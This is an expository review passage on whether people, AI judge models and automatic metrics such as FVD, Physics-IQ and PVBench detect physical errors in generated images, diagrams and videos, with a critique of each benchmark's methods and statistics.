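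Most of the models gave nearly the same answer whatever the image. GPT-5 answered "yes" for 92% of the photographs, which, combined with its score, implies that it accepted about 95% of the correct shadows and 89% of the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered "no", accepting about 25% of the correct shadows and 21% of the wrong ones. Although the two models have very different false acceptance rates, J, the difference between the rates for correct and wrong shadows, is about 0.05 for both.

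The researchers also showed each correct photograph beside its mirrored version, then swapped the two and asked again. Eleven of the open models picked the same side at least 90% of the time. Random guessing would be right in both orders for 25% of pairs, but the median model was right for only 4.85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in both orders for 45.5% of pairs and chose correctly in 63% of all trials. Asking the open models to reason step by step made little difference on average.

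The open models could usually detect a missing shadow, choosing a photograph with the correct shadow over one with none about 80% of the time. But they failed to relate the shadow's direction to the rest of the scene, although the photographs contained enough evidence to do so. When the judges could compare the candidates with a predicted shadow drawn by FLUX.1 Kontext, their average accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. One open model, Gemma 4 31B, improved from 50% to 90%, about the same as the students.

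These results concern one kind of error, and newer judges may do better, but *TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in a broader test of generated images. It collected human ratings of pictures from five recent generators, then asked GPT-5.5 to rate each picture's consistency with the real world from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5 gave almost every picture a high score, and on one set of prompts it gave identical scores to all the rated pictures from three of the five generators.

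TerraVis gives the same judge a more detailed procedure. The judge checks each picture for 18 types of violation, such as impossible anatomy, objects that pass through each other, and implausible scale. It counts a violation as major if it affects a main subject and minor if it affects only a peripheral detail. The score is exp(−(M + m/2)), where M is the number of major violations and m the number of minor ones. A picture with no violations scores 1, one major violation reduces the score to 0.37, and two reduce it to 0.14.

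This raised the rank correlation with human ratings to 0.44 on one set of prompts and 0.43 on another, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the pictures. Popular metrics of image quality and of fit to the prompt did worse. One of them, CLIPScore, ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large first among the five generators on everyday captions, while human raters ranked it last.

The human ratings used as a reference can be wrong. In one picture, TerraVis found that the print in an open book was malformed marks instead of writing. Two of the three raters had given the picture 5 out of 5 and the third had given it 3, so the combined human score was a perfect 1.0. Fu and colleagues checked the picture and agreed with TerraVis. When TerraVis is judged by its correlation with human ratings, this correct detection counts as a mistake.

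TerraVis also makes errors that people don't. It flagged a coiled, furry growth on a cat that all three raters considered entirely normal, and counted the growth as three kinds of violation. In another picture, it found nothing wrong with children whose hands and arms were so distorted that every rater gave the lowest mark. The raters also disagreed with each other about one picture, giving it 1, 3 and 5. Fu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each problem is, but a correlation of 0.44 is low enough to be consistent with all of them.

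TerraVis counts only violations that a viewer could see, so it leaves out most of the small perspective errors that measurement would reveal. Its rankings also favour generators that draw simpler scenes, which have less to get wrong. FLUX.2-dev came first on the more varied prompts, according to both TerraVis and the human raters, perhaps because it often draws such scenes.

### Diagrams as graphs and labels

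In a diagram, the connections between boxes, the wording of the labels, and the positions of points on a curve matter far more than the lighting. An evaluator can compare these structural features with a specification, which is harder to do with a street scene.

*SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests generated diagrams by turning them back into graphs. It uses 500 figures from scientific papers, each showing how a method works. Software records each figure's components as nodes and its arrows as directed edges. An image generator then draws a new diagram from a description of the method, and the same software reads that drawing. It finds the shapes, reads the text, writes out the connections as code, and matches the nodes to the originals by the meaning of their labels. An arrow counts as correct if it runs between matching components in a direction that the original supports,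 even if it skips an intermediate step.

Suppose the original diagram is "collect data → clean data → train model → test model", and the new drawing has the same nodes but reverses the middle arrow. All four nodes and two of the three arrows are correct. The graph score weights nodes at 40% and arrows at 60%, so the new drawing scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80. The two drawings would look almost identical, but the new one puts training the model before cleaning the data.

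Actual scores were far lower. Gemini 3 Pro Image had the highest average graph score, 0.116 out of 1, and the older model Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.013. Their scores for visual quality and relevance were 0.535 and 0.271. Zhang, Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that an image can look realistic without having the correct structure.

The image generators' errors can't fully explain the low graph scores. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote the diagram as code, which a conventional program then drew. That program doesn't misplace arrows or garble labels, but its diagrams scored only 0.091. Some of the loss may come from the reading software. The arrows it extracted agreed with human-checked graphs at about 0.7 out of 1 for Gemini's diagrams and 0.89 for the code-drawn ones. More of the loss probably comes from the task, because a written description rarely determines a single diagram. A drawing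 can be faithful to the text and still differ from the figure in the paper. The scores are useful for comparing generators, but they don't show that 88% of Gemini's structure was wrong.

Labels are easier to check. In *CAGE*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) requested 400 school science and maths diagrams, each with a list of required labels, and used text recognition to count how many labels appeared exactly as specified. Six people with experience in educational publishing or teaching design rated a sample for visual appeal. The researchers' own method, also called CAGE, draws the diagram with code, restyles it with an image generator and then prints the labels again on top.

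| Method | Labels exactly right | Visual appeal, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three open image generators | 11–19% | 3.8–4.1 |
| DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini images | 59–74% | 3.8–4.2 |
| Code written by a language model | 96–97% | 2.0–2.1 |
| CAGE | 92% | 3.9 |

The raters liked the open generators' diagrams nearly twice as much as the code-drawn ones, although more than four-fifths of the labels were wrong. They were rating colour, polish and clarity, so their preference doesn't show that they missed the errors, and a misspelling like "Mitochondra" is easy to see when read. But a school that chose diagrams by appeal would choose the mislabelled ones. The label count also misses labels in the wrong place, so a diagram of the heart would pass with "aorta" spelled correctly but attached to a vein.

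Newer image generators cast doubt on Kukreja and colleagues' argument that this conflict between accuracy and appeal is inevitable for any one-stage method. In *Scientific Image Synthesis*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested scientific images by having a vision-language model answer questions about them, such as the value of an angle or the number of electrons in a shell. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the picture, and an image passed only if every remaining question was answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Image passed 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the best code-drawn images and 39% for the open generator Qwen-Image.

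Conventional metrics barely reflected the differences in pass rate between systems. CLIPScore ranged only from 25.0 to 25.2, while pass rates ranged from 31% to 78%. GPT-Image-1 had the best FID, a measure of how closely a set of images resembles real ones, but passed only 43% of the time.

People did much better than the metrics. Ten annotators with scientific or technical backgrounds compared pairs of images using criteria that included correctness, and their ranking of the systems closely matched the ranking by pass rate. Evaluators who know the subject and are told to check correctness can evidently tell good systems from bad ones. But that is easier than catching the error in a particular image, because a ranking averages over many comparisons.

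The remaining errors are often errors of precision. When Lin and colleagues asked for a graph of y = x ln x, Gemini 3 Pro Image drew a smooth, plausible curve that crossed the axis and turned in the wrong places. The true curve crosses the axis at x = 1 and reaches its lowest point at x = 1/e, or about 0.37. A viewer who knows this can check the graph in seconds, but to other viewers the wrong graph looks as good as the correct one.

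## Do viewers and judge models notice impossible events in generated video?

Video can contain errors that no single frame reveals, such as an object that vanishes between frames or an effect that doesn't follow its cause. The most direct evidence on whether people notice these errors comes from *Physion-Eval*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary viewers and judge models on the same kinds of clip.

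### What untrained viewers accepted

The researchers started with real footage of physical processes, using third-person clips of events such as collisions, melting and reflections, and first-person clips of somebody working in a kitchen. Five generators, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast and Kling 2.5, produced their own versions from the first frame and a caption. The researchers kept only scenes whose generated versions had clear glitches, and removed the sound. They showed 16 untrained people an even mix of real and generated clips in random order, and never showed anyone both versions of a scene. The viewers made over 12,000 judgments.

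| | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|
| J, untrained viewers | 0.249–0.371 | 0.484–0.618 |
| J, best judge model | 0.191 | 0.098 |
| Flawed clips that viewers accepted, if they accepted 90% of real ones | 53–65% | 28–42% |
| Flawed clips that Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted | over 74% | over 90% |

The ranges cover the five generators, and viewers had the most trouble with Kling 2.5 in both views. The third row is calculated, not measured. With J values this low, viewers who accepted only 20% of the flawed third-person clips would have had to reject about half of the genuine footage. That is unlikely, because they were told to reject only clips with a clear glitch. They probably accepted more than half of the flawed third-person clips, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the viewers' detection reliable.

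The judge models did worse, and most of the ten accepted nearly every video. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason at length raised J by 0.02 at most. People did better on first-person video, but the judge models did not. The researchers suggest that generators were trained on little first-person footage and handle its moving camera poorly, which would make their errors more obvious. Perhaps the judge models were also trained on too little of it to notice those errors.

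A judge model can correctly reject a video for the wrong reason. In one clip, flattened basketballs shattered instead of springing back, and experts marked the fault as starting at 2.7 seconds. Gemini 3.0 Pro also labeled the clip unrealistic, but the reason it gave was that balls turned to liquid between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. This verdict would still get full credit under J. The researchers picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

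The viewers probably scored higher than an ordinary audience would, because they knew to look for glitches and the screening had removed scenes whose errors were too subtle. The screening may also have biased the comparison with judge models in the viewers' favor, by selecting errors that people can see over errors that software might catch, such as a slightly wrong acceleration. Three authors, including the first two, work at Physion Labs, a company in this field.

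Real and generated clips also differ in ways unrelated to physics, so a viewer might reject a clip for an odd texture without noticing anything impossible. The AI company Reka avoided this problem in *PhysicalRealismBench* by rendering 250 simulated scenes twice, once correctly and once with a single violation, such as an object vanishing or passing through another. Judge models had to say which of five physical laws, if any, each video broke. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 39.5%. F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of reported violations that are real, and a judge that said every video broke all five laws would score under 20%.

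Judge models do badly even when the violation is the only difference. It is less certain whether people would do well. Reka asserts that any human would catch such errors immediately, but has not reported testing this.

In the separate expert study, experts found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person ones. For third-person video, the rate ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3. The researchers chose scenes that show a clear physical process. The generators did well on gentle scenes such as sunsets, so the rate for everyday generated video is probably lower. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same experts, with their better tools, would have found fault with real footage.

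### Where people look

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half of them real and half generated by Veo 3.1. Participants only had to describe what happened in the first 20 clips, then had to say whether each of the next 20 was AI-generated.

Participants were right 66.4% of the time, a J of 0.33. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on which mistake was more common, so participants mistook either 36% or 31% of the generated clips for real ones. This is close to what Physion-Eval found for third-person video, although it asked a different question. Some participants said they relied on logic, such as whether a scene defied the laws of nature, and others on a general feeling that it looked artificial.

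In one clip, a balloon bursts while a rod on the nearby apparatus turns into two. People asked only to describe the clip mostly watched the burst, while people checking whether it was AI-generated looked more at the rod. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly past a tennis ball that slowly changes from green to brown. Viewers who thought this clip was real spent more of their time looking away from the tennis ball. It's plausible that people miss errors because a more exciting event draws their attention away, but the evidence for this is only a couple of illustrated clips.

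The data from all the clips suggest that inattention explains only some of the mistakes. Participants who wrongly judged a generated clip to be real had looked at more places in it than those who judged it correctly. They may have searched hard in the wrong places, or the others may have stopped searching once they found something wrong.

### Which errors stand out

In third-person video, viewers in Zhang and colleagues' study did best on moving solid objects and things that bend or squash, and worst on light and heat. In first-person video, they did well on scenes of cutting, breaking and mixing, but less well on heating, friction, and flowing liquids or grains. A loaf that closes up behind the knife is plainly wrong, but few people know how quickly a pan should heat, and poured water can splash in many acceptable ways.

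These categories describe the process in the clip, not the error, so they give no separate detection rate for vanishing objects. But objects vanishing, duplicating or flickering were the most common faults in first-person clips, where viewers did best, which suggests people notice these faults fairly easily. Viewers also had higher J values for scenes that changed quickly, but this may be because generators make worse errors in those scenes rather than because speed makes errors easier to see.

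Viewers can't see some errors unless they know what the generator was supposed to show. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) gave four generators the first frame of a robot task and a description containing a hidden property. For example, the tea in an ordinary teapot might be as thick as molasses. Human annotators found 47 of the 119 clips physically plausible, but 34 of those 47 didn't show the property. One generator's clip showed the tea pouring like water and got the top mark for plausibility.

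Another generator, MAGI, accounted for 21 of the 34, often because its robot hardly moved. A nearly motionless clip breaks few physical laws, so it scores well when plausibility is the only criterion. Excluding MAGI, half of the plausible clips still failed to reflect the property.

### One question or thirteen

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had annotators mark individual physical laws as followed or violated, which gives more detail than a single verdict on whether a clip is physically plausible. Generators most often broke conservation laws, such as the rule that matter doesn't appear from nowhere. But the 12 annotators each had about 1,700 videos to label, and the two-way choice doesn't distinguish a minor violation, such as a slight wobble, from a severe one, such as a ball falling upwards.

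In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems by splitting physical realism into 13 laws and scoring each video from 1 to 5 on the two to four laws that applied to it.

| Domain | Laws |
|---|---|
| Solid bodies | gravity, inertia, momentum, impenetrability, collision, material |
| Fluids | buoyancy, displacement, flow, behaviour at boundaries, continuity |
| Light | reflection, shadow |

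Each law comes with two or three questions about things a viewer could observe. The questions for inertia are whether anything starts moving without a visible cause, and whether anything moving stops or reverses without contact or force. Only the judge models receive these questions. Human raters see one general question per law, because the researchers worried that a checklist would tire the raters and make their scoring mechanical.

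The prompts also state the expected result. Instead of just "A ball rolls across a table," a prompt describes the ball reaching the edge, falling off and bouncing on the floor. Otherwise, the generated video could keep the ball on the table and leave the fall untested.

The researchers recruited 459 annotators through North American universities and had each rate only about 13 videos to limit fatigue. Each annotator got a random set of videos in a random order, so that although one clip could still affect how a person rated the next, the effect wouldn't consistently help or hurt one generator. Annotators first worked through scored examples and never learned which model had made a clip. Afterwards, the researchers dropped 107 people who showed signs of carelessness, such as giving every law the same score or never playing the video.

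The resulting rankings are stable. When the researchers split the remaining annotators into random halves, the two halves' rankings of the eight generators had an average correlation of 0.93. Individual verdicts are less consistent. Two people who rated the same pair of clips agreed on which was better 73% of the time, excluding ties. No generator averaged more than 3.3 out of 5.

Generators averaged 3.24 for light and 2.79 for solid bodies. They may handle light better, or the raters may have missed more of the lighting errors, since Physion-Eval's viewers were poor at judging light and people accept many wrong shadows in still images.

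### How good is a judge trained on human ratings?

Lin and colleagues used their ratings to train a judge model, PhyJudge-9B. For each law or general criterion, they took the difference between a judge's average score and the human average, and divided it by the human average. This relative bias, averaged across the laws and criteria, was 3.3% for PhyJudge-9B, 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

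Bias compares average scores, not scores for individual clips, so a fivefold reduction in bias doesn't mean a fivefold improvement in accuracy. If people give two clips 2 and 4 and a judge gives them 4 and 2, its bias is zero. A judge that ignored the videos and always gave the human average would also have a bias of zero. The test clips all came from Veo 3.1, which was not in the training data, so PhyJudge-9B hadn't memorised them. However, it had learned in training how generous this group of raters was, and Gemini had not been trained on their scores.

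Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias also depended heavily on its instructions. Without the detailed questions, it rated fluids 1.86 on average, while people rated them 3.57. With the questions, its average rose to 3.29. Its predecessor was far too lenient in Physion-Eval, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was too harsh here, so a judge's strictness on one test does not reliably predict its strictness on another.

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison of individual clips. They collected human ratings of 800 videos of robots and human hands handling objects, then measured how closely judge models' scores correlated with those ratings. They also trained their own judge, RoboJudge-9B, on similar videos. The table gives the correlations.

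| Judge | Physical realism | Following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| VideoPhy-2's judge | 0.15 | 0.15 |

PhyJudge-9B loses its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro on robot videos. These differ from the videos it was trained on, so the result isn't a fair test of how it judges everyday scenes, but it does show that the training didn't carry over well. Newer general models do better, though unevenly. Scores from all but the last judge in the table agreed more closely with the instruction ratings than with the physical ones. GPT-5.5, for example, missed duplicated stickers and extra hands.

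RoboJudge-9B may have a similar problem outside its own field. When Ma and colleagues tried it on Physion-Eval, its J was 0.093, compared with 0.056 for the model they started from and at least 0.249 for the untrained viewers on every generator. Training on thousands of human ratings closed only a small part of the gap with the viewers.

### Asking judges what happened

Judge models often do better when asked about specific errors. Milkey and colleagues asked ten open models directly whether a video was plausible, and many were near chance. Eight of the ten improved when the question listed particular errors, such as objects vanishing, floating or moving without contact. On clips without a hidden property, Qwen3-VL-32B's AUC for telling plausible clips from implausible ones rose from 0.55 to 0.75.

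A judge could agree with human ratings by recognising a generator's style, without finding a single error. On the hidden-property clips, a system combining all ten models with motion measurements reached an AUC of 0.71, while giving each clip its generator's average human rating reached 0.72. The combined system still reached 0.67 among clips from the same generator, so it was not relying on generator style alone.

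Judge models seem to miss impossible events partly because they don't see the video accurately. When Reka printed random numbers on the frames of a video, a judge model read between 80% and 100% of them. It read them all when it received the frames as separate images. It also reported every number correctly in video form when the numbers ran in sequence, presumably by filling in the ones it had skipped. Giving judges the objects' positions as text substantially improved their detection of several kinds of violation, so they apparently knew enough physics to spot the errors but couldn't reliably extract the motion from the video.

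Judges have a narrower task in two tests from November 2026. *AxE* (2026) covers twenty video models, including Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5, and its judge agreed with people on 87% of 578 pairs of events. In *The Flip Test* (2026), the judge must say which outcome a video shows and ignore what should have happened. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same answer as a human on 79% of 600 videos. *The Flip Test* sampled eight frames a second because, at one frame a second, a ball can drop into a pipe between frames.

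If a judge model describes what happens in a video, a researcher who knows the right outcome can compare it with the description, so the judge doesn't have to decide what is possible. Video models got at most 31.3% of the test's real pairs right by this method. The method works only when someone knows the outcome in advance, and a judge that misreads one video in five will still cause some wrong verdicts.

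## Can physical correctness in video be measured without relying on impressions?

Researchers can measure physical correctness without asking a viewer or a judge model how a video looks. Software can compare generated clips with real footage or measure how the objects in them move, and a robot can try to act on what a clip shows. These methods still depend on human judgement about which footage counts as correct and how large an error to tolerate.

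### Comparing sets of videos

The standard automatic metric, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A neural network turns each video into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. FVD treats each set of features as a bell curve in many dimensions and calculates how far apart the two curves are:

FVD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

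μr and μg are the average features of the real and generated videos. Σr and Σg are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary individually and together, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real videos, and a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. The image metric FID applies the same formula to features of single pictures.

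Nothing in the FVD formula concerns physics, so what it measures depends on the features. These normally come from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a network can often recognise an action from a single object. If saxophones appear in only one category of training video, the network can identify "playing saxophone" without registering how the musician moves. Its features therefore tend to describe the content of frames better than the motion between them.

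To test this, Ge and colleagues distorted real videos in two ways. In one set, they mildly warped every frame of a clip in the same way, which kept the motion smooth. In the other, they warped each frame differently and slightly less strongly, which made the picture wobble badly. Most people would say the first set was closer to the originals, but its FVD score was worse, 317.10 against 310.52.

The individual frames were slightly better in the wobbling set, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion. A second experiment matched the frame quality on six collections of videos. Inconsistent warping or blurring then raised FVD by as little as 3.6%, for videos of faces, and as much as 35.7%, for time-lapse footage of the sky. FVD therefore responds to incoherent motion, but only slightly for some footage. Picking favourable clips from a large pool of motionless generated videos also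 cut FVD drastically.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain the weak response by splitting the distance into parts. The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one bell curve into the other. This movement can be split into components in different directions, whose squares add up to the total. Lee and Kim distorted the frames and found the ten directions in which the features moved most, then did the same for added flicker. They then measured how much of the flickering videos' distance from the real ones lay along each group of directions. The table gives the results for motion blur.

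| Network that supplies the features | Along appearance directions | Along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 66% | 27% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 18% | 61% |

The two groups of directions can overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%. VideoMAE-v2 learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, which seems to make its features more sensitive to motion. Ge and colleagues had already found that it reduced the bias. The decomposition explains less of the distance for actual generated videos. For clips from the generator ModelScope, with I3D features, appearance again accounted for about twice as much of the distance as flicker, but more than half of the distance lay outside both groups.

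Even with better features, FVD wouldn't test physics. A ball that rises smoothly off a table doesn't flicker, and may add little to the distance if everything else looks normal. FVD also scores whole sets of videos, so it can't identify the clip with the rising ball.

### Comparing a prediction with a filmed outcome

If researchers film what really happens, they can check a generated clip against it. Motamed, Culp and colleagues' *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 staged experiments. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. Three fixed cameras filmed every experiment twice, which produced 396 eight-second videos. A generator must produce the last five seconds of each video. It receives up to three seconds of the preceding footage, or only the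 final frame of that footage, and usually a description of the scene.

Software marks the pixels that change from frame to frame and compares where motion occurs in the real and generated clips. The basic measure divides the area where both clips show motion by the area where at least one does. If a real ball and a generated ball each sweep across 100 small squares of the picture and have 60 squares in common, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Two other measures account for when motion happens and how much there is, and a fourth compares the frames pixel by pixel. Two real takes of the same experiment scored only 0.68 on the basic measure, so the combined Physics-IQ score sets the agreement between real takes at 100%.

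The best of eight systems, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%, although its clips came out as the most realistic in a test using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a real and a generated clip of each scene, Gemini identified the generated one only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and between 75% and 87% of the time for the other systems.

Motamed and colleagues conclude that physical understanding is unrelated to visual realism. Sora's results show that realism doesn't guarantee correct physics, but the broader claim is too strong for the data. The correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, and with only eight systems the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36. Removing Sora changes the correlation to about +0.2. Sora also lost marks because it often cut to another camera angle, against its instructions,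 which changed pixels across the whole frame. Realism was itself scored by a judge model from 2024.

*Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues published in June 2026, found problems with the benchmark too and corrected 57.6% of its test samples. About a third of the prompts were unclear or wrong. One said that a ball rolled out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed, and in one generated clip the ball stopped. The new prompt says that the ball hits the duck, which makes the task clearer but also gives away part of the answer. Almost 30% of the videos contained motion unrelated to the experiment, such as the apparatus turning, and the researchers excluded this motion from the scoring.

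These corrections and a new scoring formula changed the ranking of six newer generators. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Four of the 15 pairs of generators swapped order, giving a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap) of 0.46. Repeated runs under the same rules gave much more similar rankings, so chance variation between generated clips doesn't explain the difference.

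Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new prompts stopped its camera from moving. Its earlier score had partly measured whether it followed camera instructions. So a Physics-IQ ranking of a few generators is weak evidence about which one handles physics best, especially when the scores are close.

### Is the filmed outcome the only lawful one?

A more basic objection is that a generated clip can differ from the filmed one and still obey every physical law. Water can splash in many ways. A single frame often doesn't show how fast a ball is moving or how heavy it is, so several continuations may be possible.

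The second take partly resolves this objection because it shows how much the result varies when the researchers repeat the experiment. The original formula used this information poorly, dividing the average overlap for generated clips by the average overlap between real takes. Suppose two real takes of a splash overlap by only 0.4, and a generated clip also overlaps the first take by 0.4. The clip matches the first take as well as the second take does, but dividing by the average of 0.68 across experiments gives it a score of only 59%. Rädsch and colleagues instead divide by the overlap between real takes of the same experiment, so the clip scores 100%.

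One repeat is still a poor guide to the range of possible splashes, because two takes might happen to look alike. It also doesn't help when the generator lacks information such as the ball's speed or the weights, since these are the same in both takes. Rädsch and colleagues propose treating the prompt like an exam question, so that a person who sees the prompt and the first frame could confidently predict the result. Experiments that fail this standard shouldn't count against a generator. Filming each experiment many times and comparing the generated clip with the closest take would also be fairer, though much more expensive.

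But the objection can't explain most of the gap between 29.5% and 100%. Some failures were on easy predictions, such as a ball dropping into a crate or a knife cutting a tangerine. People shown a real clip and a generated one chose the real one as more physically plausible in 197 of 200 trials. The researchers had blurred all the clips slightly to hide differences in resolution. Viewers may still have noticed other signs of generation, but they would probably have chosen more of the generated clips if most had shown outcomes that obeyed physics equally well.

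### Measuring how objects move

A video can be checked against some physical laws without real footage for comparison. An object dropped from rest falls a distance proportional to the square of the elapsed time. After one, two and three equal intervals, it has fallen 1, 4 and 9 units, so the distances covered in successive intervals are in the ratio 1:3:5. A ball that falls 10, 30 and 50 pixels in three equal intervals fits this pattern, while a ball that falls 20 pixels in each interval isn't accelerating.

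| Pixels fallen in equal intervals | Change between intervals | What the motion fits |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50 | +20, +20 | Free fall from rest |
| 20, 40, 60 | +20, +20 | Free fall by a ball already moving down |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0, 0 | Steady speed |
| 10, 30, 30 | +20, 0 | Free fall that stops accelerating |

The 1:3:5 ratio holds only if the ball starts from rest at the beginning of the first interval. Otherwise, the distance should still grow by the same amount each interval. Both tests assume negligible air resistance, so they would wrongly reject a video of a falling feather. The camera must also stay still, the playback speed must not change, and the ball must stay at about the same distance from the camera. The check also needs some tolerance for tracking errors. If the software places the ball two pixels too low after the first interval, the measured distances change from 10, 30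 and 50 pixels to 12, 28 and 50.

A falling object in a video can accelerate steadily but at the wrong rate. Suppose a tennis ball falls 20 pixels farther in each tenth of a second than in the one before. Its acceleration is 2,000 pixels per second squared. This matches Earth's gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, only if a metre spans about 204 pixels, which would make the ball about 14 pixels wide. If the ball is 41 pixels wide, it is falling with only a third of normal gravity. Viewers are unlikely to work this out, and might reasonably assume that the clip is in slow motion.

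*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates checks of this kind. One model outlines the object, another tracks points on it in three dimensions, and a third estimates distances in metres. Software then compares, for example, the object's acceleration with gravity, or its momentum before and after a collision. PVBench covers 25 physical properties. It scores 17 by measurement alone, four by measurement combined with a judge model, and four by a judge model alone. The last four concern materials, heat, electromagnetism and changes of state.

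On the same properties, measured scores agreed with human ratings much better (rank correlation 0.84) than scores from a model that judged the videos directly (0.14). The judge model gave full marks 73.7% of the time. The generators did badly on mechanics and conservation laws. Seedance 2.5, working from text, had the highest mechanics score of any system, but that score was only 30.0 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for following the prompt.

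The individual measurements vary in quality. All 12 generator configurations averaged between 2.9 and 3.1 out of 5 for velocity and acceleration, and between 1.0 and 1.2 for rotation. The generators may all be equally poor at rotation, or the software may not measure it reliably. Scores for real footage would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report any.

The scores also depend on human judgement because the researchers set the thresholds by hand. A collision gets full marks for momentum if the error is below 30%, and energy can be off by almost half. Such tolerance may be sensible given the noisy tracking, but it means that full marks aren't evidence that a clip conserves momentum exactly.

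Chen and colleagues then checked the scores against ratings from trained annotators, using 15 clips for each property. Agreement is reassuring for errors that people can see, but less so for a fall at the wrong rate, because the annotators may miss it too. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since either could be wrong. For object permanence, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.125, but people notice vanishing objects fairly easily, so the software is more likely to be wrong. The researchers attribute such low correlations mainly to clips in which the software couldn't observe the object.

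### Acting on the prediction

Some uses of video generators allow a more practical test. For example, a robot can use one as a world model to predict how a scene will change in response to an action. If the predictions are good enough, the robot should succeed at its tasks more often.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated homes and with a simulated robot arm. A planner proposes several courses of action, and the world model generates a video of the predicted outcome of each. The planner picks the most promising, carries out some or all of it, observes the result and repeats the process. The table compares each planner alone with the same planner using the best world model for that task.

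| Task | Planner | Success alone | Success with the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | Vision-language model | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | Vision-language model | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | Weaker specialised planner | 24.0% | 44.7% |

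Predicted views helped with recognition and navigation, which depend mainly on what the scene looks like from another position. Handling objects depends more on contact and friction, and there the stronger planner gained four successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. The same world model raised the weaker planner's success rate by about 20 points, so a gain in task success partly reflects how much help the planner needed.

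In the recognition task, the agent succeeded more often when the predicted views more closely matched what it saw after acting. A score for visual appeal was a much weaker predictor of success. Further training on examples of actions and their results often helped more than switching to a newer generator.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an overall video score, the average of 16 automatic metrics, with human ratings and robot tasks. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with how useful a model's videos were for training robots, and only 0.360 with success when the model itself planned a robot's actions. This fits the view that pleasing viewers and guiding robots are different skills, but the robot tests covered only six models and two tasks. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. The six didn't include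 Veo 3.1 or Wan 2.6, which were among the models people rated highest.

WorldArena also used world models in place of a physics simulator to predict how often robot control programs would succeed. A judge model classified the attempt in each generated video as a success or a failure. For both world models tested, the predicted success rates were consistently higher than the simulator's. Shang and colleagues suspect that the world models had learned too much from successful examples. The judge model could also have counted some failures as successes.

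In *World-in-World*, the planner could ignore a bad prediction. *Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the video more directly by having a robot copy it. A generator receives a picture of a kitchen scene and an instruction, and produces a video of a robot arm doing the task. Software tracks the gripper, estimates its path in three dimensions and infers when it opens and closes. A simulated arm then follows that path. The benchmark has 101 tasks, from pressing a button to opening a drawer and taking something out.

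Several of the eight models produced motions that worked, so general video generators have learned something useful about handling objects. A model that NVIDIA trained specifically for robots did not consistently beat them. But visual quality was a poor predictor of success, since models with the best visual scores often failed and some with modest scores produced workable motions. The general-purpose generators had similar average scores for physical plausibility, from 1.89 for Veo 3.1 to 2.39 for LTX 2.3, so these scores could predict little. Veo 3.1 nevertheless scored highest for carrying out the requested task.

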